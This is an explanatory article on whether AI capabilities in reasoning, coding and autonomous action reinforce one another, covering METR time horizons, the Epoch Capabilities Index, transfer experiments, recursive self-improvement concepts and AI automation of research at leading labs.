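# Do AI Capabilities Reinforce One Another, and Are They Outpacing Institutions?

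## What does it mean for AI capabilities to reinforce one another?

AI capabilities reinforce one another when a gain in one capability brings further gains, in that capability or another, sooner than they would otherwise have come. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and code. Developers then train them further to solve problems and use software tools. Researchers test these models on particular kinds of task, called capability domains, and most of the discussion concerns three domains.

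Reasoning means working out an answer in steps, as in proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Coding means writing and repairing software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical coding task in which the model must infer from a few example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a script that does it. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes. Autonomous action means carrying a job through many steps without a person choosing each one. An AI system that does this with tools such as a code editor or a browser is called an agent. One of the longer tasks in the same paper is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 while keeping all its functions intact. A person needs about eight hours to do this, writing code for graphics chips, running it, finding what broke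 and trying again. The task also involves coding and a good deal of reasoning, so the domains overlap.

The idea that AI capabilities reinforce one another and are outpacing institutions combines three claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others. One claim, called transfer, is that training or progress in one domain causes improvement in another. For example, practice at mathematics might make a model better at finding bugs. Scores that rise together are not enough to show transfer, because a larger model trained on more data may improve in every domain without one improvement causing another. Testing for transfer requires experiments that change the training in one domain and measure the result in another.

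The claim about AI research is that AI systems now do AI development work that human researchers and engineers used to do (AI R&D automation), and that this speeds up AI progress. Evidence for this claim has to come from people and companies. Uplift is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it, so an engineer who uses AI to finish two days' work in one has an uplift of two. The engineer's company may still not make progress twice as fast, because its experiments have to wait for computer chips.

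The claim that AI is outpacing institutions compares two speeds, so it can be true even if AI's growth rate stays constant. A capability that doubles every year will outpace a legislature that takes four years to pass a law.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems) and several universities, describes one such case. In it, AI becomes very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can easily check the result, but improves much less at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. AI research would then speed up with very little transfer to those broader tasks.

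### Loops, automation, acceleration and explosion

Writers often call all of this recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems improving AI systems, up to the point where a system designs its own successor without human involvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for complete automation. They therefore define four narrower terms.

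A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. This condition is easy to meet. A programmer who uses one model to write the code that trains the next has created a feedback loop, and AI has had loops of this kind for a long time.

R&D automatability means that AI can, on its own, improve technology at least as much as human researchers could at the same cost. The definition concerns what AI could do, so a company might still keep its human researchers for years after R&D becomes automatable, because new methods spread slowly or because regulation requires people in the process.

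Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems alone can keep AI progress accelerating, even when outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the processing power used to train a model) stop growing. In practice, those inputs have been growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With inputs growing this fast, rapid progress alone is not evidence that the acceleration could sustain itself.

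An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which acceleration alone does not guarantee. Suppose capability takes a year to double, then half a year, then a quarter, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The intervals add up to two years, so infinitely many doublings fit within two years. If the intervals are instead a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on, progress still speeds up forever, but the sum of the intervals grows without limit, so capability is finite at every date. This second case would still be dramatic for people living through it, but it would not be an intelligence explosion.

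The best-known early argument for an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British mathematician Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded directly from this that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

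Good's conclusion that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs another step. He shows that the machine could build a better one, but not how long each further improvement would take. Suppose each machine is 10 per cent better at design than its predecessor. If each improvement is 5 per cent harder to find than the last, improvements come faster and faster. If each is 20 per cent harder, they come more and more slowly, although every machine is still better than the one that built it. Economists have found the second pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped to popularise the term recursive self-improvement, quotes Good's passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

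Bottlenecks could also stop one capability from reinforcing another. Even a brilliant designer has to test designs, and a shortage of experimental compute (the computing power used to try out research ideas rather than train the final model) could hold up progress.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the missing step in terms that can in principle be measured. They track algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. For example, if a one per cent rise in AI capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by half a per cent, that elasticity is 0.5. Whether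 the acceleration sustains itself depends on how the elasticities combine around the loop.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI capability as a length of human working time. To build it, Kwa and colleagues first timed people doing tasks. The 170 tasks ranged from identifying a file type, which takes seconds, to software jobs of up to 30 hours. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

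AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers turned each score into a success or a failure. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve that gives the probability p of success on a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes half the time, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and has doubled more quickly since.

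An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, though people often take it for the time the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may succeed every time on some and never on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

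The horizon leaves out most kinds of work, because the tasks are nearly all software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January note by one of the original paper's main authors, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic marking, and require no knowledge of a project's history. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, so an "eight-hour task" is one that takes a newcomer eight hours. The horizon is also measured at a 50 per cent success rate, which is poor for work that matters. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 per cent reliability were four to six times shorter.

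The figures for individual models are rough. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while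 a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks call for judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

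Researchers disagree about how much the tidiness of benchmark tasks matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with what OpenAI and Google reported about their internal work. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam inferred these horizons from another index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The direction of the gap, at least, is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that models did worse on their messier tasks than task length would predict.

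### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common yardstick is the index Naam converted from, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it to get round a weakness of benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. Early models score near zero on a benchmark and later ones near 100 per cent, and at either extreme the scores reveal little about the differences between models.

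Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by stitching benchmarks together. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the middling model links the two, and the old and new models can go on one scale without ever having sat the same test. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. The formula resembles METR's:

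score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. A computer fits all three to the scores, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a rise in capability from 140 to 150 takes the expected score from 25 to 72 per cent. On a machine-learning benchmark of equal difficulty but with a lower α, the same rise takes it only from 39 to 59 per cent.

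Ten points on the index have no clear meaning outside a benchmark, because the scale is not tied to human working time. The index does track the time horizon closely. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. This is somewhat reassuring, but both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

The index gives each model a single capability score, which is a more serious limit for studying transfer. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot capture what a model can do, and their results support this. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The index combines benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing (*Frontier Lag*, 2026), so a rising ECI cannot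 show whether progress in coding caused progress in reasoning. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which are more useful for that purpose.

### Institutional response

No comparable scale exists for institutions, which work in very different ways, so it helps to treat the institutional response as three layers.

Law and regulators form one group of institutions, made up of the legislatures that pass statutes and the agencies and courts that apply them. They can compel a company to act, but they usually change more slowly than the technology they govern, which scholars call the pacing problem. They also face an evidence dilemma, because they must either act before the evidence is in or wait until action may come too late.

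Outside evaluators such as METR also test models and publish what they find. This can take weeks instead of years, but evaluators generally have no power to stop a release and depend on companies for access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

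The safeguards closest to the technology are the companies' own. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. These frameworks work only as well as the measurements behind them. In May 2026, METR warned that its task set could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A company that had tied a safeguard to a longer horizon would have had no reliable way to tell when that safeguard was due.

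## Do gains in reasoning, coding and autonomous action carry over to each other?

Gains in one domain can carry over to another, both during training and while a model is in use. A model that reasons more accurately makes fewer mistakes per step, so it can finish longer jobs. A model that codes well can write programs to check its own work.

### Transfer in training

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing and code. The result is called a "base model". In post-training, developers teach the base model to answer questions and solve problems. They can do this by imitation, where the model learns to copy worked solutions, or by reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

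Early evidence of transfer came from pretraining. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared models pretrained with and without code and found that code raised scores on natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2 per cent in relative terms. All leading models now train on code, so later experiments mostly concern post-training.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an open base model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. Its score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 per cent on a coding benchmark and from 42.6 to 57.7 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Two other copies learned by imitating a larger model's solutions. They also improved at science, but their coding scores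 fell to 21.9 and 23.5 per cent, and their scores for following instructions fell from 69 per cent to about 42.

This is probably because imitation shifts a model towards somebody else's wording on every subject, while reinforcement mostly selects among things the model could already write. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement left the model's internal representations and choice of words much closer to the original than imitation did. They saw the same pattern across more than 20 existing open models.

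Their largest gain, from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent on a planning benchmark after reinforcement, calls for some caution because the score also rose to about 69 per cent after imitation. Base models often score badly because they don't write the answer in the form the test requires. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the base model scored 13 per cent on a mathematics test, largely for this reason. Imitation taught it the format, and the score rose to 55 per cent. Reinforcement learning on a different task, finding counterexamples, then raised it to 65 per cent. The ten points gained from reinforcement learning are much better evidence of transfer than the 42 gained from imitation.

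Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, and one coding model gained 30 points in its own domain but lost 23 outside it. The researchers then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. None improved significantly on the other domains taken together.

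Mathematics and code were the exception. Among the existing models, those trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points on mathematics and 4.8 on code, while those trained only on code gained 9.5 on code and 15.4 on mathematics. Models trained on either or both lost 0.3 points on knowledge-heavy tasks such as law, finance and medicine. The results therefore support transfer between mathematical reasoning and coding, even though the study is usually treated as evidence against transfer.

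Much of the disagreement may come from the models each experiment started with. Huan and colleagues began with a base model, which had only been pretrained. Hu and colleagues excluded base models and used ones that had already had some post-training. A base model may have a lot of ability that almost any decent post-training will bring out, after which further training produces more specialised gains. This fits Hu and colleagues' results, in which the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain widened as training went on.

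An experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) makes the same explanation more plausible. In *Where and What to Reward?*, they trained copies of a base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check its answers. They trained another on open-ended conversation, using a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer, to score its replies. On a coding benchmark, the mathematics copy gained 24.4 points and the conversation copy 23.8. On a mathematics test, their scores rose from 71.6 per cent to 79.8 and 79.2 per cent respectively. Most of these gains appeared within the first 1,000 prompts.

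If practice at conversation improves coding as much as practice at mathematics does, it is hard to argue that the model learned to code from mathematics. Both kinds of practice probably brought out skills the model had picked up in pretraining. Yin and colleagues also note that a good reward model may itself recognise correct reasoning, so the copy trained on conversation may have been rewarded for reasoning too.

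In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 examples from each of six domains. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained on another domain. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output only when trained on those tasks directly. It therefore seems that transfer works best where the model already knows a good deal, and that new skills need direct training.

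Researchers also disagree about which domains help which. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports the minimum accuracy that theory can guarantee for a model trained in one domain and tested in another. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in every domain, including by 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training on other subjects barely changed the minimum for mathematics or lowered it. In Hu and colleagues' survey of existing models, code helped mathematics a great deal, but in their controlled experiment, mathematics helped code more than the reverse.

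All of the post-training experiments that reported model size used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading systems. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transferred better within that range, but what happens in much larger models is unknown.

### Reliability and the length of tasks

Better reasoning can help an agent complete longer autonomous tasks by reducing errors at each step, even if training one skill does not improve the other. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the attempt. Its chance of finishing n steps is then pⁿ. If p is 99 per cent, the agent finishes a task of about 69 steps half the time. Halving the error rate, so that p is 99.5 per cent, doubles that length to about 138 steps.

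Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for the number of steps H at which an agent still succeeds with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the feasible task ten times longer, but barely changes the score on a test of short questions. Scores on short problems can therefore be close to their maximum while autonomous ability is still growing fast. The length of task a model can complete can even keep doubling at a steady pace while each new model adds less accuracy per step than the last.

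Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, applied this idea to METR's time-horizon data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with an even chance of completing a one-hour task has a one in four chance of completing a two-hour task. The model also predicts that the horizon shrinks to about a third of that length at 80 per cent success, and to about a seventieth at 99 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter instead of a third, which is within the noise.

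The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Neither is quite true.

Sinha and colleagues tested independence with a deliberately simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. An open model with 32 billion parameters, answering directly, was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still correct by the fifteenth. If it had stayed even 99 per cent accurate on each turn, half of its runs would still have been correct after 69 turns.

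To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns that the model could see. The more wrong answers they included, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem. A plausible explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing the pattern of a text, so a record full of errors makes another error more likely.

Models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also do much more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, could not reliably add more than six numbers, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. This is some of the best evidence that work on reasoning improves performance on longer tasks. Real jobs are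 messier than addition, though, and an agent that can add 2,000 numbers may still fail at them for other reasons.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant half-life and accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the chance of failing per minute falls as a task proceeds. Hamilton's curve has a parameter, k, that equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and is below 1 when the rate falls. Its value was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this model, agents should do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

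The difference is large at high reliability. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of five hours could do tasks of about four minutes with 99 per cent reliability if its failure rate were constant, but only tasks of about 15 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99 per cent horizons are "deeply uncertain", which is a problem because a lot of useful work needs about that level of reliability.

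The failure rate may only appear to fall during a task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent fails at a constant rate within each task. The attempts that last longest will mostly be at easy tasks, so the average failure rate falls even though the rate within each task stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can exactly reproduce METR's type of curve when the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter or less of the 50 per cent horizon, as it typically is. Failure rates that rise during a task could also produce the same curve.

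Nguyen and Fithian, whose work Zhao draws on, found that when agents in METR's data attempted the same task several times, they either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 per cent of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. This suggests that some tasks are beyond a given agent, whatever their length. If so, better reasoning would extend the horizon partly by making such tasks possible, an effect the step-by-step arithmetic leaves out.

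Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that they were less accurate on the same first steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models were given in the longer version. A long task is therefore harder than a series of short ones, and the first hour of an eight-hour job may well be harder than a one-hour job.

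An agent that can recover from its errors can complete longer tasks. If it errs on one step in 100 but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. An agent is much more likely to catch its errors if it can test its work, and coding gives it a way to do that.

### Tools, checking and new training tasks

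An agent that can write code can run it, read the error message and try again. It can also write a program to search a million files or test a guess. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers.

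Goemans and colleagues argue that simple tools add less as models improve, because a good model can manage without them, while systems with many tools and turns can add more. If so, skill in each of the three domains makes the others more useful. A debugger does little for a model that can't interpret its output, and a model with good judgment about bugs gets more out of it when it can test its ideas. Goemans and colleagues offer examples rather than measurements, so the size of the effect is unclear.

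Code also supplies training tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a grader that can score huge numbers of attempts. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. For many mathematics and logic problems, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. For coding problems, the grader runs the model's code against prepared tests. Where good answers can take many forms, developers train a reward model to judge them. A model that codes well can help write the tests and puzzles that train its successor. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, each theorem had its own checking program, so code provided the reward for mathematical reasoning.

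Good automatic grading is scarcer outside mathematics and code. After removing duplicates and filtering for quality and difficulty, Cheng and colleagues kept a third of about 162,000 mathematics problems and more than half of about 32,000 coding problems, but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, less than 2 per cent. For science, they used another model to check whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. Because this check was less reliable, they filtered the science questions much more strictly.

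### Why scores rise together

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, nearly as high as the 0.79 within a category (1 would be perfect agreement). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) studied about 100 models and found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for their performance. It also found that scores on tests without any autonomous action were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

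Researchers often summarise the pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one such factor explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for the equivalent factor in human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a broader set of benchmarks and put the share at about half. The number of factors also varies between studies, and the *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one analysis that found three with another that found only one.

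None of this establishes that gains in one skill carry over to another, since more compute and data could raise every score at once. Epoch AI warns that release date and training compute inflate its correlations. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that companies work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

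Comparing models of the same age removes the common effect of time, so it can help tell the worlds apart. The evidence from such comparisons leans towards the contingent world, but it is thin. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer's common factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and the later figure rests on four models. Epoch AI found a weaker second factor, which its staff recognised as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models, good at agent tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

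Prediction across domains is uneven too. Ho and colleagues found that their combined capability score tracked the time horizon closely, but the typical single benchmark tracked it less closely. Predicting the time horizon from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair, was worse than using no benchmark at all. They had few models to compare, so this may be noise, but it is a reason not to infer autonomy from a coding score.

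Another test would use a task so unusual that no developer had trained for it. If scores on it rose with general capability, the deep world would look more likely. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. A developer could give two copies of one model the same amount of extra training, one on coding and the other on something unrelated, and compare them as agents. Yin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, though it measured performance in coding and mathematics. It found that extra training produced a large gain almost regardless of its subject, plus a small gain that depended on the subject. On the hardest competition mathematics, the copy trained on mathematics scored 14.3 per cent and the copy trained on conversation scored 11.7 per cent. So for a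 small model just out of pretraining, most of what looks like transfer from mathematics is probably the general benefit of post-training.

### Where progress is uneven

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to domains beyond software. METR found similar exponential trends in those domains but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The widest gap so far is between software tasks and operating a computer by looking at its screen.

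If one time horizon is 100 times shorter than another and both double every seven months, the shorter one stays nearly four years behind. If both double every four months, it stays more than two years behind. A common cause, such as more compute, would produce similar growth at such different levels, whereas strong transfer from software to computer use should narrow the gap.

Coding has improved rapidly while some other abilities have barely improved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents work for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56 per cent. Epoch AI also had models play a complex board game repeatedly to test whether they would learn from experience, and found little evidence that they did. A new employee who could write software at that level would be expected to improve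 by the fifth attempt.

Tasks that are hard to grade show most clearly how far transfer goes. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics raised the base model's score on a benchmark of open-ended conversation from 4 to 30 per cent, while training on conversation itself raised it to 61 per cent. An existing model trained on 46 times as many prompts, all with checkable answers, also scored only 30 per cent, so a much larger supply of such problems did not close the gap.

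When the researchers replaced half of the mathematics training prompts with conversational ones and used one reward model for both, the mathematics score stayed almost the same and the conversation score rose by 20 points. Developers who can pay for good training material in every domain may therefore be able to keep improving their models in all of them, even if training in one domain does little to improve performance in the others.

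## How much of AI research can AI do, and how much faster does it make researchers?

AI research combines reasoning, coding and autonomous action. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. She has to decide whether the idea is worth testing, write code to prepare the data and train a small model on it, run the experiment on a cluster of chips, and work out whether any gain is real or comes from a bug. Then somebody has to decide whether to use the new mix in the next big training run.

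Without a list of the tasks in AI research, it is hard to say how much of the work AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on a US database of occupations and their tasks, divides AI research into six stages (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than 60 tasks. Epoch AI used only its own judgement to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. OpenAI has since used the six stages to classify the work its researchers give to agents.

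Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both sell coding agents, so they have a reason to publish impressive numbers, but they have also published some important caveats.

### Writing code

AI has taken over more of coding than of any other stage of AI research. According to internal data in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* reports a similar share at OpenAI.

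The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the share of the work it does. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers have still had plenty of work. At Anthropic, engineers set the goals, direct Claude and review what it writes.

Output per engineer is somewhat more informative. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

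Many Anthropic staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude has also become better at vague assignments. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, so the rates may be inaccurate. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, found that a debugging option was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

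### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model the same small research problem. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

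Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. Code that engineers have spent years tuning would leave much less. The comparison with earlier models and with people is more useful, since they all worked on the same code. The test also involves an unusually convenient kind of research, in which somebody else has set the goal and a computer can measure success immediately.

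The data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cover a wider range of work. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less total time than people worked. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025.

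The share of compute that OpenAI devoted to internal coding inference (running trained models to write code for its own staff) grew 100-fold over six months, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Although this is the most dramatic OpenAI figure, it is one of the least informative, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent and so must have started at 1 per cent or less. The growth mainly shows that OpenAI had been using very little compute this way. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures don't directly measure research progress.

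Much of the agents' work is keeping experiments running. OpenAI found large increases in the use of agents to give technical help and to watch training runs for signs of problems. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical support on one of the main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. This work is mundane, but researchers lose time when they have to wait for help.

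OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system needs a lot of supervision. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

### Choosing questions and reading results

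There is much less evidence that AI can decide what to study. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning. This could understate the agents' role in planning, since recommending that a project be dropped takes few words. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks. In some cases the systems outperformed human experts. AI also helps analyse results by drawing charts and finding patterns across many runs. But Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect tasks such as coming up with ideas and choosing between them.

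Anthropic tried to test this kind of judgement on real work. It collected 129 moments from sessions in early 2026 in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models each session up to that moment and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the AI's suggestion and what the researcher had done. It chose Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025.

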